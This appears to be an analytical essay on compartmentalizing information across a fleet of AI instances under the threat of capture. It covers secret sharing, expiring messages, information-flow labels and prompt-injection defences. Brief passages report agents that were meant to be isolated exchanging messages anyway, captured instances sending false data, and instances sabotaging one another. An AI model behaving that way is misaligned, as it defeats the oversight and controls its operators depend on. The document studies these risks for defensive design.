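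The commercial models generally described their own walls more accurately and wrote more informative messages, but they told the builder to remove blocks much more often than necessary. Each director noticed something that looked wrong from its side, and the builder spent its turns on their corrections instead of adding blocks. Nath and colleagues conclude that good individual messages don't guarantee good cooperation.

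Their experiment is weaker evidence of how much performance is lost by dividing information, because the main comparison includes no director that sees all three walls. Some of the commercial models may be bad at judging three-dimensional structures from text. The software also gave the builder a short list of correct moves each turn, so the builder may have made progress even with vague directions, and a director that asked for fewer changes may have had an advantage. Still, the results are a reason not to expect the loss to shrink with every new model.

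Newer models can also avoid conflicts by cooperating less. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 instances build a game in a shared codebase. Instances of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 often worked on the same files, and many of their changes were never accepted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each instance kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high rate of accepted changes with a lot of work on shared files. None of the games was any good, so the number of accepted changes is a limited measure of success.

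Giving instances separate work is sensible if the task allows it. In a search for security flaws in 15 software projects, Anthropic compared 45 instances of Mythos Preview that could talk on a forum with instances that worked alone on assigned parts of the code. In those parts, both groups found flaws at roughly the same rate per unit of computing. Isolating instances would lower efficiency only slightly in work like this, where one search doesn't depend on another. However, the forum group also found many flaws elsewhere, because its members could choose where to look and specialize.

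The second interpretation is correct for the part of the loss that comes from what messages leave out. The work on probability reports shows that even a very capable recipient can't make up for a message that omits a fact the decision depends on. Experiments in which the copies may say anything hardly measure this part. The other losses should shrink as models get better at asking for, checking and combining information, though we can't yet tell whether those losses will disappear in large teams. None of these studies divided a problem among 50 or 100 copies of a model as strong as Mythos 5.

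The avoidable part of the coordination loss may be hard to remove. People have had much more practice at talking to one another than language models have, and groups of people still concentrate on what everybody already knows. But copies of a model may be easier to correct, because one change to their training or instructions reaches all of them.

None of the experiments involves an enemy who captures an instance, so they measure only the benefits of communication. One of the four rules in the most promising remedy, which helped pairs solve puzzles, requires a copy to write out the combined facts from both sides before it proposes an answer. This puts the whole problem into the contexts of both copies, so an enemy who captured either one afterwards would learn what both had known.

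## Ways to limit knowledge at a lower cost in coordination

An operator who fears capture can use several techniques that let a fleet act on shared information while each instance holds little of it, or holds it only briefly. These techniques fail in different circumstances, so the right choice depends on whether the enemy is more likely to cut the fleet's radio links, reach its headquarters or capture a vehicle without anyone noticing.

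### Plans agreed in advance

Instances with the same standing orders can act together without exchanging messages if the orders tie their actions to a set time or an event they can all observe. For the river crossing, headquarters might write: "Cross by the second bridge at ten on Friday night. If it is down, use the third." Every column can read a clock, and any column at the river can see whether the bridge is standing. The enemy has no radio messages to intercept, and jamming doesn't stop the columns.

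However, the plan is now in the context of all forty supply instances, and capturing any one of them reveals it. Headquarters can reduce this risk with a version of the sealed orders that navies gave their captains to open at sea. It encrypts the plan, stores the encrypted file on every vehicle and broadcasts a short key on Friday evening. Someone who captures a vehicle on Wednesday finds a file he can't read. If he keeps the file and hears the broadcast, he learns the plan when the columns do, which leaves him a few hours to react instead of two days.

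All forty columns have to receive the key. If each has a 95% chance of receiving a broadcast, the chance that all of them do is only about 13%. Three broadcasts raise this to 99.5% if the failures are independent, but an enemy who jams the whole valley makes them fail together. The columns therefore also need an unencrypted instruction for what to do if they hear nothing, which a captor can read. He learns little from "stay where you are", but that instruction leaves the troops without fuel. "Use the second bridge" gets the fuel to them but reveals the route.

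A plan also covers only what its writers foresaw, so it would not help if the enemy mined the bridge without damaging it. Agent software can have the same limitation. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) discusses CaMeL, a defence in which a model writes its whole plan before it sees any outside data. Neither hostile text nor useful discoveries in that data can then change the plan.

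### Secrets that expire

Resistance groups that asked captured members to stay silent for 48 hours were relying on the members' secrets going out of date in that time. An instance can't stay silent, but its software can delete old information before anyone captures the instance. Headquarters could give each message a lifetime, after which the software deletes it from the instance's context and files.

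Suppose an instance receives information at a steady rate and deletes each item after $h$ hours. Headquarters notices a capture after $d$ hours and stops sending. The captor gets everything stored at the moment of capture and everything that arrives before headquarters notices, or $h + d$ hours of information. If headquarters takes a day to notice, cutting $h$ from 48 hours to six reduces what the captor gets from 72 hours of information to 30. Cutting $h$ from six hours to one reduces it only to 25. Deleting information quickly is therefore of limited use to a fleet that notices captures late. Similarly, changing passwords every morning doesn't lock out a captor if headquarters sends the new ones to the captured instance.

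Software can attach such limits to the information itself. *MNC* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests a system in which each message carries a record of who may receive it, for what purpose and for how long, and whether the recipient may forward, log or save it. A program outside the models checks these limits at every step. Xu and colleagues sent the same short messages with and without the checks. The checks reduced the success rate of forbidden uses, such as forwarding a message or reading it after it expired, from 99.9% to 0.4%, while 99.6% of legitimate messages still arrived.

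A captor who controls the machine can immediately turn off the checks or copy the memory, so expiry protects only what the software has already deleted. Deletion can also be incomplete. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent's software can delete temporary data, such as tool outputs and session history, when a task ends. But an update to the agent's long-term memory may already have copied some of that data into permanent files.

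### Splitting a secret into pieces

The fleet needs the key to the sealed orders only once, but must not lose it if the enemy destroys the machine that holds it. Shamir (1979) observed in *How to Share a Secret* that keeping a key in one well-guarded place is most secure but unreliable, because a single accident can destroy it. Keeping copies in several places protects against such an accident but gives a thief more chances to steal the key.

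Shamir's scheme divides a secret into $n$ pieces so that any $k$ of them recover it, but $k-1$ reveal nothing about it. He begins with eleven scientists who want to lock a cabinet so that any six of them, but no fewer, can open it. They would need 462 ordinary locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Even a cabinet that any three of five people can open needs ten locks and six keys per person.

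His method uses a curve instead of locks. Three points determine a parabola, but any number of parabolas pass through two points. Headquarters can therefore hide a number as the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and give each instance one other point on the curve. Suppose the secret is the number of the bridge, 2, and headquarters wants any three of five supply instances to be able to recover it.

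1. Headquarters picks a prime number larger than both the secret and the number of pieces, say 13. In all the calculations that follow, it keeps only the remainder after dividing by 13.
2. It picks two random numbers from 0 to 12, say 9 and 3, and forms $q(x) = 2 + 9x + 3x^2$.
3. It calculates $q(1)$ to $q(5)$, which are 1, 6, 4, 8 and 5. It gives one of these pieces to each of instances 61 to 65 and erases the rest of its working.
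4. When three instances want the secret, they combine their pieces. For pieces 1, 3 and 5 the formula is $10q(1) + 2q(3) + 2q(5)$, which gives $10 + 8 + 10 = 28$, and the remainder is 2. The multipliers depend only on which three pieces the instances use.

Suppose the enemy captures instances 61 and 63 and reads pieces 1 and 3. He can work out that the secret is the remainder of $18 + 2s$, where $s$ is the piece that instance 65 holds. If $s$ is 0 the secret is 5, and if $s$ is 1 it is 7. Each of the thirteen possible values of $s$ gives a different secret. Because headquarters chose its two numbers at random, the captured pieces don't make any of these secrets more likely. If he thought before the capture that the four bridges were equally likely, he still does.

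The table compares this with simpler arrangements. It assumes that in a given week the enemy has a 10% chance of reading each machine and each machine has a 10% chance of breaking down, all independently.

| Where the secret is | Chance the enemy gets it | Chance the fleet loses it |
|---|---|---|
| On one machine | 10% | 10% |
| Copied in full onto five machines | 41% | 0.001% |
| Split among five machines, any three recover it | 0.9% | 0.9% |

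An enemy who steals pieces one at a time can eventually collect three. Shamir's remedy is to issue new pieces from a new curve that hides the same secret, since pieces from different curves don't fit together. Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues built a scheme around regular renewal in *Proactive secret sharing*. Subbiah and Blough (2005) explain in *Practical Share Renewal for Large Amounts of Data* that, with such renewal, an enemy who gets fewer pieces than he needs in each period learns nothing, however many periods he has. With the numbers above, his chance of getting the secret within ten weeks is 77% if the pieces never change and 8% if headquarters renews them every week. This assumes that a break-in gives him only that week's pieces.

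However, *Using Byzantine Quorum Systems to Manage Confidential Data* describes existing renewal methods as needing a lot of computation and communication, and warns that renewing large amounts of data could make a system unavailable for significant periods. A fleet would therefore do better to encrypt its log once and split only the key.

Splitting a secret also has drawbacks. The holders have to reach one another, so a column that loses its radio link cannot use its piece, and whichever machine combines the pieces then has the whole secret. These drawbacks are acceptable for something the fleet does occasionally. In Shamir's example, a company's cheque-signing device accepts pieces from any three executives, rebuilds the signature key, signs the cheque and destroys the key, so a dishonest executive needs two accomplices. An army could likewise require pieces from three instances before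 its guns fire. But splitting gives little protection to a fact that every column needs all day, because every column would have to rebuild it.

A turned instance can also hand over a false piece. If instance 65 gives 6 instead of 5, the sum is 30, the remainder is 4, and the columns go to the fourth bridge. A fourth piece, if honest, would reveal the error, because four true points lie on one parabola and these would not. If only one piece is false, the others could identify it from all five.

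### Passing on conclusions instead of sources

Instance 70 needs to know which bridge to use, but it may not need the photographs used to choose it. Xu and colleagues' system is designed for messages like this. In their example, one agent knows when a user is free and why, and another only has to book a meeting. The developers list possible messages in advance, from the full explanation to a single free time. The software discards any that don't contain enough for the recipient to do its task, then sends whichever remaining message reveals the least.

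Xu and colleagues tested the system on 600 runs of tasks in which agents hold private information, using three small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The agents succeeded in 57% of runs with limited messages, compared with 37% when they shared everything. The researchers also trained or prompted five attackers to guess the private fact from the agents' messages. When the agents shared everything, the best attacker was 33 percentage points more accurate than when it saw only the final result. With limited messages, the advantage was 3.5 points.

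Sharing less therefore helped these agents, perhaps because small models are easily distracted. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) found mixed results for stronger models, in a test where instances of the same model traded resources with each other. Instances of GPT-6 Sol achieved 97.7% of the largest possible gains when they had only rough information about one another's preferences, and 90.8% when they had full information. For GPT-6 Luna, full information raised the share from 68.9% to 79.0%. The instances had separate interests, so these results may not carry over to a fleet with one goal.

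Limiting messages can reduce success when the recipient needs some of the private evidence. In 400 cases that Xu and colleagues designed this way, agents that shared everything succeeded 87% of the time and agents with limited messages 68%. But sharing everything disclosed forbidden information in 58% of the cases, compared with 4% for limited messages. A trusted broker that received the private evidence, did the calculation and sent back only the answer raised success to 80% and lowered forbidden disclosures to 2%.

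The broker had to handle 42% of these cases. On the 600 ordinary runs, the version with a broker and a cap on total disclosure succeeded only 38% of the time, because the other agents often failed to use the broker's answers in their plans. This version also took 41% longer than sharing everything and used 26% more text.

The cap exists because messages that are harmless on their own can together reveal a secret. The software estimates how much each message adds to what an observer could infer, and stops when the total reaches the cap. When Xu and colleagues tightened the cap to a tenth, success fell from 57% to 42% and the best attacker's advantage fell from 4.8 points to 1.2.

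A conclusion is also harder to check than a source, which helps a turned instance. Instance 70 might notice that photographs show the wrong bridge, but it would have to trust the sentence "the third bridge is clear".

### A protected hub

Headquarters can act as the broker for the whole fleet. The one-way links described earlier already let the drone instances report to a well-guarded instance in the rear. That instance can also choose the route and tell each column only where to go next. Anyone who captures a column then learns only its next few turns.

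Giving a column more legs of the route makes it more independent but less secret. Suppose the columns contact the hub at the end of each leg. A column that holds the next $k$ legs reveals $k$ legs if captured, and it has to stop only if the link fails $k$ times in a row. If the link fails one time in five, the chance of getting stuck after a given contact is 20% with one leg, 4% with two, and 0.8% with three. This assumes independent failures, and jamming would again make them cluster. Columns near the enemy's transmitters therefore need more legs, although they are also the most likely to be captured.

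The hub becomes the most valuable target because it knows everything and the other instances obey it. An enemy who took control of it could direct the whole fleet. A second hub protects against the destruction of the first but gives the enemy another place to attack. A less risky safeguard is an encrypted backup whose key is split among five instances, any three of which can restore the records on a new machine. Requiring several instances to approve the most dangerous orders would also limit what a captured hub could do. Neither step prevents the hub from being overloaded. In the experiments with large teams of copies, the teams in which one copy became a hub never solved the hardest problems.

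Software developers also use a protected centre, mainly to keep lies out. Jing and colleagues report that many recent designs separate an agent's "brain" from its "hands". *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes one such pattern, which uses two models. The privileged model can use tools but never sees untrusted data. The quarantined model reads the untrusted data but has no tools, and it stores its results in variables that the privileged model can pass on without opening. An attacker who hides instructions in a document can mislead the quarantined model, but that model can't act on them.

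A hub that plans a crossing can't leave every report unread, because the route depends on their contents. Kolluri and colleagues note that the original pattern allows the reader to return an answer from a fixed list. With such a list, Instance 12's report could reach the hub only as "mined", "clear" or "unknown". This would stop a turned instance from sending the hub orders, though it could still choose the wrong word.

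### Deleting, restarting and replacing instances

An operator can delete everything an instance has learned and restart it with a few chosen facts, whereas a human courier can't forget the addresses she has memorized. Pirch and colleagues propose something similar for ordinary agents, modelled on the way an operating system gives each program its own memory. Each task would run in a fresh context containing only what it requires and return its result through a defined channel. In the fleet, headquarters could start an instance with five facts about tonight's crossing, collect its answer and delete it. An enemy who captured the machine during the task would find those five facts, and one who captured it afterwards would find only the weights.

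Someone still has to choose the five facts, and the 9/11 Commission found the same difficulty with need-to-know rules. A fresh instance also lacks the notes of the one it replaces, so it can miss patterns that take several days to show. Deleting the old instance doesn't delete others' copies of its messages.

The fleet can also replace a lost member much faster than an underground can. When the Francs-tireurs et Partisans lost a group leader, his lieutenant had to find a safe way to contact the next level up. Headquarters can start another copy of instance 12 on a spare computer, load the last saved memory and connect it to the drones. However, if the enemy has turned the old instance, two instances will now claim to be instance 12. Headquarters has to give the replacement new credentials and tell all the other instances to ignore the old one, and any instance whose link is broken will miss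 the warning.

If headquarters noticed the capture late, the saved memory may already contain the enemy's false reports. Headquarters then has to go back to an earlier version without knowing exactly when the capture happened. Jing and colleagues warn that such a rollback is much harder when several agents share a memory.

Headquarters could replace all its instances once a day, whether or not it suspects them, so that it doesn't have to detect every capture. A captured instance would then stay in use for a day at most, much as renewing the pieces of a shared secret makes the old ones useless. This works only if the new instances start on machines that the enemy doesn't control, since otherwise he would capture each replacement as soon as it started.

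### How agent software enforces compartments

Many of today's agents have no such divisions. Pirch and colleagues examined four programs that people run on their own computers to handle email, files and other tasks: OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. Some restricted which files or websites the agent could reach, but none deliberately isolated one task from another. Every tool's results went into the same context, where they could influence whatever the agent did next. The software sometimes dropped old data when it summarized a long context, but it did this to save space. The comparison left out coding assistants, which usually run under tighter control.

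Agents may communicate even when they are meant to be kept apart. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages.

Even without an attack, information tends to spread to agents that shouldn't have it. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, ran 485 scenarios with different arrangements of agents. In arrangements of more than two, protected information reached the added agents in up to 52.2% of cases. They then tested a filter that checks each message for protected information and alters the message only if the recipient may not have that information. With the filter, 29.3% of unauthorized disclosures remained, compared with 96.7% without it. Removing all sensitive information from every message left 28.3%, but let through only 20.5% of permitted disclosures, compared with 94.1% for the filter.

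Nearly all the remaining leaks occurred because the filter failed to recognize the secret. Software can easily apply a rule about who may know what, but it can miss a secret that a model has reworded.

Information-flow control relies on labels attached to data, so the software doesn't have to recognize secrets in the text. Each item of data has a label, such as a list of who may read it. Anything a model writes after reading several items gets a label that combines all their restrictions. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, if A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text derived from both. Before the agent sends a message, the software checks the recipients against the label. If any of them may not read the message, the software blocks it or asks a person to approve it.

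The method errs on the side of blocking. Suppose only headquarters and the supply instances may read the crossing plan. Once an instance at headquarters has read the plan, it can't send even "move two kilometres east" to a drone instance, because the software can't determine whether the plan influenced the order. Labels become stricter with every step, which researchers call label creep. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that every item can end up with every label, which makes tracking labels pointless. It suggests softer labels that estimate how much an output reveals about each input.

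Several studies have measured the cost. Kolluri and colleagues report that earlier systems completed up to 30% fewer tasks on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office jobs such as handling email and bank payments. They object that this compares agents that may never ask for approval with agents that may ask as often as they like. They therefore counted the tasks that OpenAI's o3-mini completed without asking anyone:

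| Type of agent | Tasks completed without asking |
|---|---|
| Must ask before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Labels decide when it must ask | 35.5% |
| Labels, with untrusted data hidden in variables | 50.1% |
| The same, and the agent knows the rules | 59.1% |

The last agent does better because it can plan around the restrictions, such as by not opening data it can do without. A fleet's operator could similarly tell instances which information would restrict whom they may talk to. An instance at headquarters could then send its orders to the drones before opening the crossing plan.

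*Language-Based Agent Control* tested newer models in software modified so that a helper agent obeyed any hostile instruction it read, which is closer to a captured instance. In 735 runs for each of four models, label checks stopped every attack, but the agents completed only 40% to 48% of their tasks. Without the checks, they completed 67% to 76%, and 16% to 42% of the attacks succeeded. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that methods that run a model several times or track each variable also slow agents down substantially.

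Most of this work is about hostile text and assumes that the enemy doesn't control the agent's own software. Someone who has seized instance 12's computer controls any label checks that run on it, so a fleet would have to run the checks at headquarters or on the recipients' machines. Checks there could limit what instance 12 received before the capture and what it can send afterwards, but not what its captor reads from its memory.

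How the agents are arranged also affects how much coordination is lost. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this without running any language models. They generated a thousand random tasks of 20 steps each, some of which depend on others, and divided each task's steps among five agents. Some steps bring in secret data. Any agent that handles the data, even only to relay it, counts as holding secrets from then on. They measured the loss as the share of steps that bring in secret data or that an agent takes after receiving some, because strict software might block those steps.

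With four secret steps, agents connected through a hub lost about 5 percentage points more than agents that could talk directly to whomever they needed. A hierarchy lost about 4 points more and a ring about 3. Across the nine fixed arrangements, those with more direct links almost always lost less (rank correlation −0.96). Adding agents also reduced the loss, because each has a separate context. But if every agent is linked to every other, the number of links to monitor rises from 10 with five agents to 190 with twenty. Assigning the secret steps to a few agents reduced the loss in every arrangement.

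These results count against using a hub. A hub limits what a captor can learn from the exposed instances, but under strict labels it collects every secret and passes the restrictions on to everyone it relays messages to. The extra 5 points are a modest penalty, though the simulation counts steps that software might block, not tasks that failed. The simulation also has no way to relax a label, which a real hub would need to do to tell a column "take the third bridge" without making the order as secret as all the reports behind it. Gregory and colleagues conclude that no arrangement of agents can avoid the loss without such a mechanism, which they leave for future work.

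## Whether compartmentalization brings organizational friction back

The techniques for limiting knowledge cheaply all leave some loss, because somebody has to decide in advance who needs what, or an instance has to wait while its question goes through a check. The claim that this loss amounts to the old friction of human organizations rests on five premises:

1. An enemy will capture some of the fleet's instances.
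2. He can read whatever a captured instance holds, or turn the instance against the fleet.
3. A prudent operator therefore limits what each instance holds.
4. These limits take away part of the fleet's shared context.
5. The copies coordinate better than people because they share context.

If all five hold, the limits remove the copies' advantage over people, and organizational friction returns.

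### Which instances an enemy can reach

Headquarters could run its planning instances in a bunker far behind the river and let them share every report and draft of the plan. The limits would then apply only to the hundred instances in vehicles.

Suppose that in a given week each vehicle has a 2% chance of capture and the enemy has a 0.1% chance of breaking into the planners' bunker. If all forty supply instances hold the full plan, the enemy gets it with probability $1 - 0.98^{40}$, or about 55%. If only the planners hold it, the probability is 0.1%. The danger of capture is therefore a reason to limit what the exposed instances know, but a weak reason to limit what the planners know.

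However, the planners still have to tell instance 70 where to go, and it has to report back what it finds. The friction arises mainly between the instances that know the plan and those that carry it out. The Manhattan Project had the same friction between Los Alamos and Oak Ridge.

Friction depends on who makes the decisions that combine several instances' information. If the drone instances only report and the planners choose every turn, the exposed instances hardly need one another's information while the radio works. If instance 70 has to decide by itself whether a damaged bridge will hold, it needs facts that the planners may have kept from it.

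### How long a stolen plan stays useful

A fleet might also let its instances hold the whole plan and change the plan before an enemy can use it. Suppose headquarters replaces the plan every $H$ hours, and the enemy needs $T$ hours after a capture to read the plan and move his guns. If the capture comes at a random moment, he can use the current plan with probability

$$1 - \frac{T}{H}$$

or not at all if $T$ is at least $H$. With a new plan every six hours, an enemy who needs four hours can use what he captures a third of the time. If he needs two hours, he can use it two-thirds of the time. The method works well only if plans change about as fast as the enemy can react, and an enemy with his own AI would spend almost none of that time reading.

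Every change also has to reach every instance. If each of the forty supply instances receives an update with 99% probability, all of them receive it about 67% of the time. With four changes a day, there is only a 20% chance that no column misses one. On the other days, at least one column follows an old plan, which is the sort of friction the operator was trying to avoid by not using compartments. A turned instance would also keep receiving the new plans.

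Revising the plan also can't protect facts that stay the same for weeks, such as the locations of the fuel depots and the number of lorries.

### When limits are worth having

Even a cautious operator shouldn't always limit what instances know. Let $q$ be the chance that the enemy captures an instance with the full picture, $D$ the extra damage that the full picture lets him do, and $L$ the coordination cost of dividing it. Limits are worth having if

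$$qD > L.$$

In the earlier example, where the fuel and ammunition columns each knew only their own stock, $L$ was about 6.3. Suppose an enemy who learns both stocks can spoil a delivery worth 40 but can do nothing with only one. The limits are then worth having only if the chance of capture is above about 16%.

An operator will rarely know $q$ or $D$ this well, and the people who set the limits may not weigh protection and coordination equally. Officers who write a fleet's access rules could have the same incentive to share too little that the 9/11 Commission criticized in government. Their career incentives could then harm the fleet through its rules, even though the AI instances have no careers to protect.

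### Asking for what is missing

An instance that starts without some information can still get it later. Messages between instances take few resources, so instance 70 could start with almost nothing and ask headquarters for each fact when it needs one. If the fleet's log has a thousand entries and tonight's crossing depends on five, a captor would find five entries in instance 70's context instead of a thousand.

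This works for questions the instance knows to ask. Instance 70 will ask whether the second bridge has mines, but it may not ask whether the depot on the far bank has moved, because nothing it has seen suggests that depots move. O'Reilly's *Why Multi-Agent Systems Need Memory Engineering* describes the same problem in ordinary software, where nobody is keeping secrets. Each agent has its own context and can't see what the others don't send it. An assumption that was true at the third step of a job may be false by the seventh, and the agents relying on it don't find out. In complicated jobs, the list of things agents need to tell one another grows faster than their designers can anticipate.

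Headquarters can reduce the problem by sending warnings without being asked, but then it has to know what instance 70 is assuming. If the enemy jams the link, no answer comes. If he only listens, he can infer from a burst of messages from forty vehicles on the same evening that something is about to happen, even if he can't read them. If he has turned instance 70, he can ask the questions himself and collect the log five entries at a time. A cap on the number of questions would slow him down, but it would also stop an honest instance on an unusual night when it needs twenty answers.

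Letting instances request information when they need it therefore restores much of the context lost to compartmentalization if communication links are reliable and the questions are predictable, but it restores little in a crisis when the radio is jammed.

### Whether more capable models need less shared context

Copies in separate compartments still have the same weights, so they share habits and conventions, and they can still have the same goal. Their advantage therefore depends only partly on shared context, and it may depend on it less as models improve. In the puzzle experiments, the strongest models lost far less from working in pairs than the weakest did.

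Some work also divides so well that sharing the context would be wasteful. In *Agent Swarm*, Doubleword, which sells computing for multi-agent systems, describes checking 512 files of its own software. It estimated that a single agent would process about 300 million tokens, mostly by rereading its own growing record at every turn. A group of agents that each saw a limited part used 5.6 million, about a fiftieth as many. The comparison doesn't cover how many faults the agents found. Other jobs take fewer tokens when a single agent does them. *Many Multi-Agent Systems Are a Workaround, Not a Destination*, by lambpetros, reports that researchers at the University of British Columbia converted many groups of agents, each into a single agent with several skills. This halved the tokens used, with output of comparable quality.

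Better models can also infer more from what they see, so instance 70 might guess from fresh tyre tracks that others have used a road safely. But some facts leave no traces, so the coordination cost $L$ would remain however good the models became.

### McEntire's experiment

Jeremy McEntire, head of engineering at the holiday-rental company Wander, doubts that better models will help much. In *The Organizational Physics of Multi-Agent AI* (2026), a preprint, he claims that groups of AI agents fail for the same structural reasons as human organizations. His agents became dysfunctional even though they had "No career incentives. No ego. No politics", as he writes in a passage quoted in CIO's *True multi-agent collaboration doesn’t work* (2026).

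In Pulse 2.0's *Interview With Jeremy McEntire About The Organizational Physics Of Multi-Agent AI*, McEntire describes his main experiment. He had four arrangements of agents build the server side of the same application from seven small services that work together. All four used the same model, had a budget of $50 and were scored under a scheme he had registered in advance.

| Arrangement | Score | What went wrong |
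|---|---|---|
| One agent | 100% | Nothing |
| A coordinator with workers | 64% | The coordinator avoided delegating, because the workers' parts might not fit together |
| Eight agents who coordinated only through shared files | 32% | The services did not fit together at any of their boundaries |
| A pipeline of specialists with reviews between stages | 0% | It planned for five stages and wrote no code |

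McEntire had designed the pipeline to resemble a corporate software department, and had added six safeguards against the failures he expected.

Published accounts of the experiment disagree on basic points. In the interview, the pipeline spent $1.90, but McEntire writes in *Your Agentic AI Is Recreating the Meetings It Was Supposed to Replace* that it used the whole $50. The single agent's result was 28 out of 28. In the interview, this appears to be a score on one job, but CIO reports it as 28 attempts, and Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology News' *Agentic AI Swarms Degrade Decision-Making* reports it as 28 programming tasks. If it was one job and each arrangement tried it once, the comparison consists of four runs, and chance could account for some of the differences.

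The most recognizable examples of bureaucracy come from runs outside the main comparison, since the pipeline in that comparison never wrote any code to review. McEntire's reviewing agents rejected code four times with 69 objections, none of which identified a verifiable error. Of two rulings made 28 seconds apart, one rejected a component and the other forced its approval. Nine verification stages each recorded that zero out of zero tests had passed. McEntire also ran a pipeline on another server job and on a chess program.

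The job was also small enough for one agent to keep track of all of it, so a team had little to add. The army can't copy the winning single-agent arrangement because one instance can't direct a hundred vehicles that lose contact with each other.

His claim about better models depends on a calculation of overhead, meaning work such as writing status reports and settling conflicts. If every agent is linked to every other, he puts the overhead at 25.5% with three agents and 69.4% with fifteen. If the agents are linked through a hub, it grows by only about half a percentage point for each added agent. He states in his abstract that the overhead does not depend on the models' capability, and gives the variation as 0.0000. Measurements of language models nearly always vary a little, so a variation of exactly zero probably means that his formula leaves out capability, in which case he assumed the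 result. Even if the formula is right, it doesn't support the idea that compartments bring friction back, because compartments remove links and would reduce this kind of overhead.

McEntire's point about summaries is more relevant to compartments. He relies on a theorem called the data processing inequality. If $X$ is the original information, $Y$ a summary of it, and $Z$ something made only from the summary, then

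$$I(X;Z) \leq I(X;Y),$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. Nobody further down the chain can recover what the summary left out. His model puts the loss in the coordinator's arrangement at about 74% of what the original specification intended, which is what a chain of six stages would lose if each dropped a fifth ($0.8^6 \approx 0.26$).

In most software, agents can avoid this limit by rereading the original specification, because the theorem applies only if $Z$ depends on $X$ through $Y$ alone. A need-to-know rule creates that condition by forbidding instance 70 to look at the photographs on which the sentence "the third bridge is clear" is based. The information loss among McEntire's agents may have come from poor design, but a compartmentalized fleet would accept such loss deliberately.

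He also reports a result that favours short messages. He tried giving one agent another's internal activations, much like the direct exchange that Patel expects between copies. A well-chosen message of 15 tokens achieved 98.8% of the possible benefit. But a message that short can't be enough for tasks in which the recipient needs more facts than it can hold.

### Learned habits or unavoidable losses

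McEntire gives two explanations for his agents' behaviour. In the preprint, he attributes it to the structure of any group that works through summaries. In his essay, he also writes that the models learned to talk about work instead of doing it because their training text came from organizations that do the same. Other writers favour learning or imitation. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, in Schneier on Security's *AI & Humans*, suggest that groups of agents resemble human teams more by nurture than by nature, since developers model them on people. *More Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, a summary of research by Mert Cemri and colleagues at Berkeley, notes that designers often model groups of agents on human organizations, so the agents can fail in the same ways.

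If the agents fail because they learned bureaucratic habits, developers could train them differently. If they fail because designers copied the structure of an office, designers could choose another one. Neither change would remove losses that come from passing on summaries. McEntire can't separate these explanations because he used one model, trained on human writing, in a pipeline he modelled on a human company. His experiment does show that a group can fail without ambitious or tired members, but that is a weaker claim than saying it fails the way human organizations do.

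*Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) summarizes a Berkeley study in which people annotated about 1,600 records of agents at work in seven popular systems. The systems failed between 41% and 87% of the time. Failures between agents often happened because an agent couldn't work out what the others needed to know. Checking the work against the overall objective improved results by 15.6%, so some of the failures were avoidable.

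*Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts the failures in 1,642 records, apparently the same collection, into the problems that organization theorists consider universal. The failures fit almost perfectly. But if every group with a goal faces these problems, most failures of any group would fit them, so this is a weak test of whether agents fail as people do. *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, which examined five systems on more than 150 tasks, lists organizational breakdown as one of four categories, along with unclear specifications, conflicts between agents and weak checking of results. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports that agents' failures often mirror those of human teams but can be more common, because the agents think differently from people. Operators therefore can't tell how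 much friction to expect just because agents fail in similar ways to people.

### Which sources of friction return

Human organizations suffer friction from several sources, and compartments bring back only some of them.

| Source | Among people | In a fleet with compartments |
|---|---|---|
| Clashing interests | Members also want promotion, money or safety | Returns only if instructions conflict or an enemy turns an instance |
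| Missing information | Nobody told them, or nobody could | Returns, because the operator withholds it deliberately |
| Misunderstanding | Members interpret words through different experience | Returns in part |
| Delay | Reports wait for readers and orders for signatures | Returns when an instance must ask, or wait for a check |
| Fear | Soldiers freeze, and subordinates hide bad news | Does not return |
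| Fatigue | Tired people make mistakes | Does not return |

Compartmentalization does not make an instance afraid or tired, so a fleet of copies should keep that advantage over people however strictly its operator divides information. An instance's recall weakens as its context grows, which can resemble fatigue, but headquarters can restart the instance.

Clashing interests are harder to rule out. McEntire cites a result by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel about a sender who knows something and a receiver who must act on it. In their standard example, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, all equally likely. The receiver wants to choose an action equal to that number, while the sender would prefer the action to be higher by $b$. The sender can then usefully distinguish at most $N$ messages, where $N$ is the largest whole number for which

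$$2N(N-1)\,b < 1.$$

Suppose the number is the danger at a crossing, and instance 12 has orders that make it more cautious than instance 70. If $b$ is 0.01, there can be up to seven grades of warning. At 0.1 there can be only two, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", and at 0.25 the reports are worthless. If the goals are identical, $b$ is zero and the reports can be exact. A small difference in standing orders could therefore make reports much vaguer, if the instances behave as strategically as the theory assumes. A model trained to report honestly might give the exact number whatever its orders, which would be an advantage over many people. Compartments don't cause such differences in orders, but they make them hard to find, as in the experiment where three instances sabotaged one another's work.

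Misunderstanding returns because each instance interprets messages using its own context. Suppose instance 12, which has orders to watch for enemy vehicles, reports that a crossing is "clear", meaning that it has seen none. Instance 70, whose orders warn about mines, takes "clear" to mean that there are no mines. Two copies with the same weights would probably give the word the same meaning if they had the same orders. Nik Kale, an engineer at Cisco, told CIO that people fix this by walking over to a colleague's desk and asking what he meant, and that agents don't have such conversations. Agents can ask if their software lets them, but in a fleet with strict compartments it may not, because instance 12 would learn from the question that a column is coming.

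Unlike people, AI instances read and answer in seconds, so the slowest step is likely to be waiting for a person to approve an exception to the rules. An operator could let software approve most exceptions, but someone attempting capture would then need to deceive software instead of a person.

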